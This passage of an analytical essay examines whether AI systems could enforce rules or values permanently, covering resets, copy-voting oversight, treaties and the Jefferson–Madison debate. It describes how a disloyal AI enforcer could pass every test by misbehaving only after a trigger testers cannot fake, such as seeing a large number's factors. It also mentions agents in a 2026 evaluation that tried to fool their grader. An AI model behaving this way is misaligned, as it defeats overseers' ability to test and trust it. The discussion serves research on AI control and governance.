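To protect the data against earthquakes and careless technicians, Finnveden would keep it at five sites, with 25 copies in all, and replace any failed site within a day. Trammell asked whether a civilisation that spent 96% of its storage on backups would lose out to rivals that did not. Finnveden answered that it would need this protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers, and that these would take up little storage. That seems right, but the assumption that the five sites fail independently is weaker, since an enemy would attack all of them on the same day.

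### Keeping the enforcers loyal

Perfect storage is not enough to keep an AI enforcer's values from changing, because the enforcer has to learn about the world it works in. Learning sometimes changes people's values, and it may change an AI system's too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not assume that anyone can rule this out for a single system, so they look for an institution that keeps working even if the values of some of its members drift.

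Suppose an AI inspector has monitored data centres for ten years and now wants to exempt a new kind of computer. The institution starts up several fresh copies of the original system, which have learned nothing since the founding, and explains the case to them. It gives each copy the evidence in a different order, then has them debate and vote. If the copies hear an accurate summary of the inspector's reasoning and conclude that the exemption breaks a rule they never wanted broken, the institution resets the inspector. It resets systems with routine jobs often in any case, and has less experienced copies watch the systems whose jobs require long experience. Treating people this way would be monstrous, and the researchers acknowledge that it may also be wrong to treat some AI systems this way.

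The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises. A disloyal system could pass every test by misbehaving only when it saw something the testers could not fake. For example, finding the factors of certain very large numbers is extremely hard but checking them is easy, so the system could wait until it saw such a number's factors. The Forethought paper suggests supervising a system whenever it meets something unprecedented, or reading its intentions from its internal workings.

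### Five votes or one?

Voting works very well against random errors. Suppose five copies each independently make the wrong decision 1% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three err on the same decision. The chance that exactly three do is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², and the chance of four or five is tiny by comparison, so the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 decisions.

However, copies of one system are not independent by default. They have the same training, so an argument that fools one may fool them all. If they share every flaw, five copies are wrong as often as one. The third column of the table shows what happens if a tenth of each copy's errors come from a flaw that all of them share.

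| Number of copies | Wrong majority if errors are independent | If a tenth of errors are shared | If all errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

An institution that makes a thousand decisions a day by a vote of seven copies would get one wrong every eight years if the copies' errors were independent. With the partly shared flaw, it would get one wrong every day, however many copies it added. Giving the copies different evidence, as Finnveden and his colleagues suggest, removes some shared errors but not those that come from training. Systems built by different teams would share fewer flaws, but then most of the voters would not be copies of the founders' original.

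Wei Dai, commenting on the Forethought paper, describes how a shared flaw could defeat the scheme. In his example, a civilisation commits itself to producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for a design that seems to produce twice as much from the same resources. The new design produces something else, but the argument exploits a mistake that all the systems tend to make, so any copy that checks it will approve it.

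Finnveden replied that the institution could have the argument reviewed under many different conditions. It could also give most of its systems narrow jobs and let none of them do anything resembling philosophy, though he said this seems like a bad idea. Dai doubts that the systems' work could be kept separate from philosophy, because new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely. Dai also thinks that whether lock-in is feasible matters less than how much value it would sacrifice, since a method that gave up 99% of the future's value would still count as feasible.

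### Why dominance matters

Loyal enforcers can still lose a war, so the last part of the argument assumes an institution with uncontested economic and military power. It would keep backups all over the world, and only very rare natural disasters would be big enough to destroy them all. Strikes could not disrupt it, because AI systems would do all its essential work. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving for space and growing powerful there. It could still let people change its policies by voting.

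The Forethought paper argues that such an institution could afford to have an AI system watch every person on Earth, although it probably would not need to. By the paper's figures, renting computers roughly equivalent to one human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. The price would have to fall about a hundredfold before a rich world could consider paying it. That would take 8 to 26 years at the rates of decline the paper reports for past decades, though AGI might speed it up.

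Dominance also makes it easier to align the AI systems. Alignment here means that the systems pursue the institution's goals competently, so that any failures are mistakes rather than sabotage. An institution without rivals can use slow, expensive systems and study them for years before relying on them, but a country still racing for dominance doesn't have that time. The argument is therefore stronger for a broad coalition that already controls most of the world's computers and armies than for a single ambitious state.

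Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the parts about storage and dominance as solid and are less certain about alignment and drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology to do so. When Michael Plant objected that they seemed to contradict people who expect alignment to fail, Finnveden replied that such people mostly agree alignment is possible in principle but doubt that anyone will achieve it in time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman leave that question open, but they expect that misaligned AI systems will probably rule the world if people fail.

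### A constitution with its own police

MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, applies the argument to constitutions. In his scenario, a dominant country, company or alliance trains an AGI to understand its constitution and to want to enforce it. It then gives the AGI power, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and reloads the original from time to time to check that the systems in daily use have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

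Giving enforcement to AI systems would answer Levinson's question about why people with armies obey judges, because the army would consist of machines built to obey. But it would not fix badly drafted rules. An AI system enforcing Hungary's old constitution in 2010 would have let Fidesz replace that constitution, since every step was legal.

The institution does not have to be permanent from the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10% chance of failing in each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten of these doubling periods, or more than 10,000 years. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each period, it has an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. Both figures assume that the annual risk of failure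 falls from each period to the next, and no government in history has sustained that for long.

### Treaties between machines

Two countries that don't trust each other might use the same method. If both gave their military and police AI systems the goal of upholding a treaty, a new government could not simply order those systems to break it, so unlike Lincoln's promise, theirs would bind later leaders. MacAskill thinks that both sides might want such a treaty to avoid the losses of war, and that it would not have to last forever.

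Each country would have to check that the other's AI systems really aim to uphold the treaty. This requires *interpretability*, the ability to work out from a model's internal numbers what it is trying to do. Each would also have to check that the systems it inspected are the ones running the other's weapons, and that the other has no hidden systems that escaped inspection. Interpretability does not help with these checks, for which inspectors would need access to military computers, perhaps with help from the chip monitoring that some draft agreements propose. Governments will be reluctant to grant inspectors this access, because someone who can read a model's weights may be able to steal them.

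Current work is a long way from meeting these requirements. MacAskill relies on future advances in interpretability and says only that they would make such treaties possible in principle. As an example of progress, the Forethought paper cites an OpenAI team that in 2020, after a lot of work, understood a small part of one neural network in great detail. People could not do this for every part of a large model, so the paper suggests having many AGIs do it. But then each country would also have to trust the AGIs that did the inspecting.

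That may be difficult, since the agents in OpenAI's 2026 evaluation tried to fool their grader. AVERI's trial audit did not use the model weights. A method that catches most disloyal systems would be valuable to an ordinary regulator, but a treaty about armies has to work even when a government is trying to defeat it.

### New cases and old instructions

Even a perfectly loyal AI system may not know what its founders would have wanted. Suppose a constitution gives every adult citizen one vote, and a citizen then makes a million digital copies of herself. A fresh copy of the founders' AI would have to learn what digital people are before it could decide whether they may vote. Its answer might depend on who taught it and the order in which it learned the facts.

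The Forethought paper treats disagreement between differently informed copies as a warning sign. When the copies cannot agree, the institution can choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic and keep its systems away from the disputed question in future. It could go further and halt technological progress, so that hardly any new questions arise. This would keep the rules stable, but the sacrifice would be enormous.

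Another option is to name one central interpreter and have all the other systems follow its rulings. This would keep them from fighting over different readings, but the shared reading could still be wrong, and after a thousand years nobody could ask the founders what they meant. Narrow instructions are therefore safer for AI systems than broad ones. An AI system can probably recognise a prohibited weapon for a long time, since it needs to catch only the clear cases, whereas an instruction to "preserve democracy" will become ambiguous much sooner.

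### Several powers instead of one

The assumption that one institution will dominate has drawn the most criticism. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, written a year before the Forethought paper, Karnofsky accepts that advanced technology could remove many sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and a government's inability to see what its citizens are doing. He is less sure that it could remove competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad.

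Karnofsky gives several reasons why this competition might end. The first country to automate scientific research could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. But he says he is far from confident in his reasoning. He thinks that if competition continues, the most productive and aggressive may fill the galaxy, which Hendrycks fears on a smaller scale.

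Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, is more sceptical. He points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change greatly, and that software "rots" even though it does not die. He concludes that lock-in requires a single power to take over the world and somehow keep its values stable, and he doubts that AI will improve suddenly enough for this to happen. The resets in the Forethought paper partly answer this objection, because they would undo changes inside a system. But software often stops working because the world around it has changed, and a reset does not fix that.

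Finnveden concedes that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. He still sees a reasonable chance that one institution will dominate, that all the powers will agree on a stable compromise, or that each will make itself stable while defence remains easier than attack. He admits he believes this largely because these outcomes sound plausible and he has heard no strong argument for an alternative. His reasoning justifies taking lock-in seriously, but it is too weak to support a treaty design that relies on lock-in.

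It is also unclear what would happen if there were several of these institutions. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, asked whether natural selection would resume among immortal institutions with conflicting values. It probably would unless they could bind one another by treaty, and then they would again face the problem of inspecting each other's AI systems.

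### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

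Executives at rival companies had been criticising the idea of handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept such a handover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, and that only some of them welcome it.

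On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei said it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. According to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

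The executives' stated views are closer than the quarrel suggests. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say people should remain in charge, and their companies all sell AI that does more and more by itself.

Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to enforcement, though. Counting the chips in a data centre is a task, but deciding that a government has broken a treaty and shutting down its computers is closer to governing. An AI system could begin with the first job and gradually take on the second, especially if sanctions follow automatically from its findings, as in Young's proposal. Giving people the power to overrule the system would prevent this, but they could also use that power to suspend the rule. Enforcement would then last only as long as they and their successors allowed it.

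## The case against permanent rules

Critics of permanent rules want later generations to keep the power to overrule an AI enforcer. They argue that a rule can last too long, and that better enforcement makes this worse because it also preserves the rule makers' mistakes.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson argued against permanent rules in a September 1789 letter, now published as *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that each generation may use it but does not own it. If a man's debts could stay attached to his land after he died, he could spend the income of people not yet born. Jefferson thought a whole generation had no more right to do this than one man did.

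Jefferson then calculated how long a generation's authority lasts. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he worked out that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, he argued, a debt lapses because most of the people who could have agreed to it are dead. He applied the same limit to every constitution and every law.

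Adults live longer now, so Jefferson's calculation would probably give a limit of over thirty years in a rich country. His rule relies on death to remove old majorities, so if lawmakers stopped dying, the calculation would give no limit and the rule would not help people born under an immortal majority. *Persistent Path-Dependence* takes this possibility seriously because advanced AI might lead to a cure for ageing or to minds that run on computers.

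Jefferson thought laws should expire even though later generations can repeal the ones they dislike. He argued that the power of repeal would be enough only if a majority could always get its way. In practice, representation is unequal, factions take over legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and every bill has to pass various checks. For example, a company that profits from an outdated AI licensing rule might block its repeal for years, but would find it harder to get the rule passed again after it expired.

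### Madison's reply

James Madison answered in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He admired the idea but doubted that it would work. He pointed out that the living inherit improvements as well as debts. If one generation borrows to repel an invasion, its descendants benefit too, so it is fair for them to help repay the loan, even if that takes more than 19 years. Similarly, when an AI safety rule prevents a disaster, later generations pay for compliance but also benefit from it. Madison added that what a generation passes on should not burden its successors more than it benefits them, and an outdated AI rule could fail that test.

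Madison also objected that a constitution remade every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age, that each revision would create new factions, and that a failure to agree might leave the country without a government. If ordinary laws lapsed too, he argued, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would have less reason to work hard. Companies would likewise invest less in complying with an AI law that was about to lapse.

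Madison concluded that people consent tacitly to a law if they don't object to it. Without this assumption, everyone who came of age would have to agree to every existing law, including the principle of majority rule. This is a strong argument against Jefferson's deadline, but silence is evidence of consent only if people are free to object and have some chance of succeeding. AI could weaken that evidence further. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that a future regime could design its citizens, whether biological or digital, to endorse it. These citizens would never object, so by Madison's test they would be consenting to all of its laws.

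Later scholars have tended to side with Madison, at least in the *Intergenerational Justice Review*. Its *Editorial* (2017) reports that contributors thought lasting constitutions served future generations. Madison wrote that he would be glad if Americans kept Jefferson's principle in mind, to help stop them from placing unjust burdens on their successors, but he had little hope that they would.

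Jefferson's principle also supports some restraints on the living. A usufruct is a right to use land without ruining it. If a generation repeals a good AI safety rule and causes an irreversible catastrophe, it takes far more from its successors than an old law would have.

### What the drafters don't know

Jefferson's argument was mainly about rights, while the modern version is mainly about ignorance of the future. People who write AI rules today know little about the systems that will exist in 2060, and perhaps even less about what people will value then. The moral philosopher William MacAskill told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society shared with AI would look like. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Stein treats this uncertainty as a reason to keep possibilities open, since later generations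 will probably understand more than we do.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that values built into today's governance systems may outlast the moral understanding behind them. It also predicts that institutions which keep reacting to the latest alarm will lose the experts who can plan ahead. If so, nobody may be left who can recognize a mistaken rule. This is speculation about the coming decades. The danger would be greatest if AI systems could enforce rules for millions of years, as Finnveden and his colleagues think possible.

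MacAskill revives Jefferson's remedy in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, proposing that major new laws and institutions end after, say, 20 years unless legislators reauthorise them. The limit could be a total amount of computation instead of a number of years. If the world's computing power doubled every year, the computation that would take 20 years at the initial rate would be done in about four, so reviews would come sooner when AI was advancing faster.

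He thinks temporary rules are best suited to questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have or who may use the resources of outer space. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on definitive terms began after five years, and the new terms took effect four years later. Nine years was acceptable for satellites, but if AI advances quickly, interim terms could govern the whole period in which the important decisions are made.

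### Why keeping choices open takes some stability

A society that lets its AI rules lapse may not be free to choose what replaces them, because one company or army may have become so strong in the meantime that nobody else has a say. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill calls this problem the "lock-in paradox". He argues that people have to fix some institutions in place to prevent a more complete lock-in, because otherwise the ideologies that produce the most military power will suppress the others.

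MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection". Forethought describes this as a stable state, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a good society would be. It might last for centuries, so it would need institutions more durable than almost any that exist now.

He also thinks that ruling out permanent control would make AI development safer. If rivals knew that the winner of a race could not impose its values forever, they would have less reason to cut corners to win. But they would have to believe that the winner could not change its mind later, so the guarantee against permanent rules would itself have to be permanent.

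Hanson objects that any body strong enough to limit competition could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. MacAskill suggests, for example, an international limit on how populous any single country may become, similar to antitrust law. A body that could enforce this could probably enforce much else. Hanson guesses that central regulation would make values converge much faster than competition would, though he accepts that competition may eventually do the same. His objection is a good reason to divide the power to protect open choices among several bodies, even if this makes them slower to act.

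*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schliesser, criticises MacAskill for paying too little attention to institutions. It argues that anyone who fears rigid values should study the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse.

### Can procedure be permanent and substance open?

A common compromise is to entrench the way people make decisions but let the decisions change. Elections, independent review and the right to amend would be very hard to abolish, while a legislature could still change what AI companies may build.

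In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how a constitution can rest on the consent of the governed if it pre-empts their later consent. According to graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Holmes*, he answers that inherited procedures protect democratic debate as well as limit it. This seems right, since people who had to agree on how to vote before every vote would rarely decide anything else.

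However, procedure and substance are hard to separate. The United States used to admit free and slave states in pairs, a procedure that protected slavery for decades. A rule about who may vote is also procedural, but if people can make digital copies of themselves, it could determine the result of every later election.

Procedures may also need substantive rules to protect them. Elections mean little if the army's AI systems obey one person, so *How to Make the Future Better* suggests requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and buying military AI from several suppliers. The second rule is not purely procedural, because it would prevent any company from becoming the only supplier.

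Even a permanent commitment to open debate favours some values over others. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill and his movement are acting as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. MacAskill wants open-minded and exploratory values to guide the future, but many people have closed-minded or cautious moral views, and Schliesser thinks real pluralism has to tolerate them. For example, a religious community that believes its law is perfect may see a permanent right to revise every law as an attack on its faith.

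Procedures can also survive on paper after they stop mattering. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that emergency powers have tended to expand and become normal, from the Roman dictators to modern constitutions. It expects something similar if a superintelligent system takes on some of the work of government. People would see that the system made better decisions and would hand it more and more of them. Parliament might still vote on every law without understanding any of them. A narrow agreement could also grow. *Persistent Path-Dependence* warns that a worldwide commitment to a few minimal moral norms might gradually lead to a much fuller lock-in.

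It may be more useful to ask whether people who come to believe a rule is wrong could still gather evidence, persuade others and change course than to ask whether the rule is substantive or procedural. A ban on one kind of AI weapon is substantive, but people could still do all this under it. They might be unable to if an AI system permanently enforced today's voting rules, even though those rules are procedural.

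### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Suppose a rule has probability *q* of being mistaken. If people can amend the rule, they will correct it with probability *c* if it is mistaken, and wrongly repeal it with probability *r* if it is good. Assume for now that keeping a mistaken rule does 1 unit of harm, as does losing a good one.

If nobody can ever change the rule, the expected loss is *q*. If people can amend it, the expected loss is *q*(1 − *c*) from mistakes they fail to correct, plus (1 − *q*)*r* from good rules they repeal. Entrenchment is therefore better only if

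(1 − *q*)*r* > *qc*.

With *q* = 0.3, *c* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.2, the left side is 0.14 and the right side is 0.24, so the rule should stay amendable. With the same *c* and *r*, entrenchment would be better only if the drafters were more than 80% sure that the rule was right.

Jefferson argued, in effect, that *c* is low when he complained about repeal. If lobbying halved *c* to 0.4, the right side would fall to 0.12 and permanence would be slightly better, because a right to amend does little good if people can't use it. Jefferson preferred automatic expiry, which makes it easier to remove mistakes but also to lose good rules in a deadlock. The table compares four designs, all with *q* = 0.3 and with invented values for *c* and *r*.

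| Design | *c* | *r* | Expected loss if both mistakes cost 1 | Expected loss if losing a good rule costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the rule | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A supermajority can change it | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| An ordinary majority can change it | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.46 |
| It expires unless renewed | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 3.52 |

When the stakes are equal, the supermajority does best, but only because it stops three-quarters of the wrongful repeals and a quarter of the corrections. If it stopped half of each, its expected loss would be 0.25, which is worse than an ordinary majority's. It is an open question whether a real supermajority can tell good changes from bad ones this well.

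The last column covers mistakes that could be irreversible. Suppose losing a good rule brings a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe 100 times as bad as living with a mistaken rule. Losing the good rule is then, on average, at least 10 times as bad as keeping a mistaken one, and permanence becomes the best of the four designs. In general, if losing a good rule does harm *L* and keeping a mistaken one does harm *M*, permanence is better than ordinary amendment when (1 − *q*)*rL* > *qcM*. With the original numbers, *L* has to be more than about 1.7 times *M*.

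But a permanent rule can also do irreversible harm. It might deny protection to AI systems that turn out to be capable of suffering, or ban a technology that people later need to survive. If the harm from that mistake is also set at 10, every figure in the equal-stakes column is ten times larger, and the supermajority is best again. The threat of catastrophe therefore justifies permanence only for rules that would do comparatively little damage if they were wrong. A narrow ban on AI systems that help amateurs make pandemic viruses might qualify. A rule about the rights of AI systems probably would not, because it could do great harm if it were wrong and nobody knows enough to make *q* small.

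The formula also treats the choice as a single event, but people can pass a good rule again after repealing it, unless the catastrophe comes first. A rule that is right today may become mistaken as technology changes, so *q* tends to rise with time. Both points favour allowing amendment when the harm from a wrongful repeal is reversible.

Founders are also likely to underestimate the chance that a permanent rule is mistaken, because almost anyone with the power to make one will feel sure it is good. *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that refusing to lock in one's values can seem reckless, since fascists might take power later, but that a fascist could reason the same way about democrats. Somebody other than the founders should therefore estimate the chance of a mistake.

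## Why some arms control and environmental treaties lasted

Most of the statistics so far come from national constitutions, but an international agreement on AI would be a treaty. Some treaties have restrained powerful states for half a century, while others collapsed or stayed in force but had no practical effect. Comparing treaties on similar problems suggests some reasons why.

### How often states leave

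States seldom withdraw from treaties. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 had ever had a member withdraw. In most five-year periods, states gave up between 0.5% and 1.3% of all the memberships they had ever taken on. Even at 1.3% every five years, a membership has a 77% chance of lasting a century, compared with 2.6% for a typical constitution.

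These figures make treaties look sturdier than they are. Helfer left out treaties between two states. States leave those much more often, and they end as soon as one side leaves. A government can also stop obeying a treaty without leaving it. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* lists several ways to do this, such as withholding funds, reinterpreting vague terms or not taking part.

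Helfer thinks negotiators face a trade-off when they write the rules for leaving a treaty. If leaving is easy, more states will join and they may accept stricter obligations, but each will invest less in complying because its partners might leave. If leaving is hard, states may refuse to join, or may break the rules when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and its members later agreed to phase them out. Governments report their own production and trade, while scientists around the world measure the gases in the air. Cheating saved only the modest cost of switching to a substitute. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost.

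The economist Scott Barrett gives the treaty's design much of the credit. Members may not trade in these chemicals, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). The threat worked so well that, when Barrett was writing, members had never had to carry it out. Poorer countries got looser limits at first and, after 1990, money from a fund that covers their costs. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. China and India refused to join until the others agreed to create the fund. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

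Members of the Montreal Protocol first try to reach consensus when tightening the limits on a listed chemical. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the richer members and a majority of the poorer ones. The new limit binds every member six months after formal notice, including those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Barrett counts seven adjustments and amendments in the first eleven years.

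Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and in 2016 its members extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Compliance has not been perfect. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman note that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose again in China. Nobody had reported making it, but monitoring stations in nearby countries detected it in the air, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

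### The Kyoto Protocol

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol capped richer countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 at an average of about 5% below their earlier level. China and India had no caps, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Because their economies had shrunk, Russia and Ukraine received caps far above what they emitted, and they could sell the unused allowances to other countries.

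Cheating on the Kyoto Protocol was easy to see, but nobody had much reason to do anything about it. In 2005, Canada's emissions were 25% above their 1990 level, although its cap would soon be 6% below that level. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it also negotiated its own cap for that period and could ask for a looser one. Barrett points out that even this penalty was not legally binding, because making it so required an amendment that never took effect. Canada left the treaty in 2012 without penalty.

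The countries that kept their caps met them, some by buying surplus permits. A second round of caps ran from 2013 to 2020 but gained legal force only on its last day, because governments took so long to ratify it. The Protocol still exists but has not limited any country's emissions since.

Kyoto also shows that end dates are a bad idea when a treaty is meant to influence long-term investments. A coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years, so a five-year cap gives a company little reason to build something cleaner. Montreal's cuts were permanent, which made it worthwhile for companies to invest in substitutes.

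### Why large treaties may achieve little

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models environmental treaties. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a simpler version, in which five identical countries each decide whether to cut pollution. Each cut costs the country making it 4 units and gives all five countries, including that one, 3 units each. A country that cuts alone loses 1 unit, so without a treaty no country cuts. If all five cut, each gains 15 − 4 = 11 units.

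Suppose all five sign a treaty, and signatories always keep their word. A country that leaves saves 4 units and loses only the 3 that its own cut gave it, so its payoff rises from 11 to 12. The remaining four keep cutting because they still gain 8 each. By the same reasoning, a second and a third country leave. When two are left, each gains 2. If either left, the other would stop cutting and both would get nothing, so they stay. The two members gain 2 each and the three outsiders gain 6 each, for a total of 22 units out of a possible 55.

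The treaty grows if cutting becomes more expensive, since the members then need more partners to make it worthwhile.

| Cost of cutting | Countries that sign | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all five cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 55 |
| 8 | 3 | 21 | 35 |
| 11 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 14 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row every country signs, because the agreement would collapse if even one left, but each gains very little. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, where *c* is the cost of cutting and *d* is the benefit each country gets from one country's cut. If *c* is 149 and *d* is 1, a treaty can have 150 members, and each gains 1 unit.

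Barrett gets a similar result if the countries meet repeatedly and might cheat. Under the usual repeated-game condition, cooperation ends forever after a breach, but the countries would then rather forgive the cheater and start again. A threat is therefore believable only if the countries making it wouldn't lose too much by carrying it out, and in a large group they may lose a lot. In this model, two sufficiently patient countries can always sustain cooperation, but three sometimes can't.

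The model assumes that all countries are identical, which isn't true of real ones. Karp and Simon (2012) also show that the pessimistic result depends on the particular formulas Barrett and others chose. Under other assumptions, a large coalition can form even when there is much to gain from cooperation, and cheaper pollution cuts can increase membership. So large membership is a reason to ask what a treaty achieves, but it doesn't prove that the treaty achieves little.

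### Trade threats and side payments

When making the cuts costs a country 4 units, it gains only 1 unit by staying out of the treaty. If members could refuse to trade with outsiders without losing anything themselves, and each outsider lost 2 units as a result, all five countries would join. The total gain would rise from 22 to 55 units, and members would not have to carry out the threat.

A threat to restrict trade with outsiders works only if the treaty has enough members. Suppose there are five countries, and each one outside the treaty loses 0.4 units of trade for every member. When two countries have joined, an outsider loses 0.8, which is too little to make it join, but a third member raises the loss to 1.2, which is enough to bring in the remaining two. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals,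 had ratified it, so outsiders risked losing most of the market from the beginning.

Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was believable because, without the restrictions, production could have moved to those countries. Broad trade sanctions over climate would be less believable, since they would hurt the countries imposing them and might start a trade war.

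Payments can help persuade countries that have less to gain to join a treaty. Suppose the fifth country is poorer and values each cut at 1 unit instead of 3. It would lose 3 by joining, but the other four would gain 12 in total, so any payment between 3 and 12 could make all five better off. Each rich country would still prefer the others to pay, so payments work better when the threat of trade restrictions keeps the payers in the treaty.

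### A 25-year treaty that became permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. The others may use nuclear power, and the five promised to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to make weapons. A country that cheats successfully gets a nuclear weapon, so cheating is far more tempting than it was with CFCs.

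Italy, West Germany and other states did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons forever under a treaty whose effects they couldn't foresee. Negotiators therefore gave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a 25-year term, after which a majority of members would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, and states without nuclear weapons received promises on disarmament and stronger reviews in return. This history suggests that an end date can help bring hesitant states into a treaty, which members can later protect by making it permanent.

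The treaty has needed that protection. In May 2026, its five-yearly review conference failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) mainly blames a dispute over Iran's breaches of the treaty, and reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that members still expressed general support for the treaty, but Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) argues that they have done little to act on that support.

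None of this released anyone from the rules, which still bind 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). If members had chosen another 25-year term in 1995, they would have had to renew the treaty in 2020, in the middle of these quarrels. They might have succeeded, because an extension needed only a majority, while the reviews work by consensus. But permanence also weakened the bargaining position of states without nuclear weapons, which can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five nuclear powers fail to disarm.

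The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a mixed record. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered most of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many states then accepted more intrusive inspections. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. American alliances are part of the reason, because they gave countries such as Germany and Japan a substitute for a bomb of their own.

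### Inspected and uninspected weapons bans

The conventions on chemical and biological weapons are easier to compare, because nearly the same states belong to both and each bans a whole class of weapons. The biological convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

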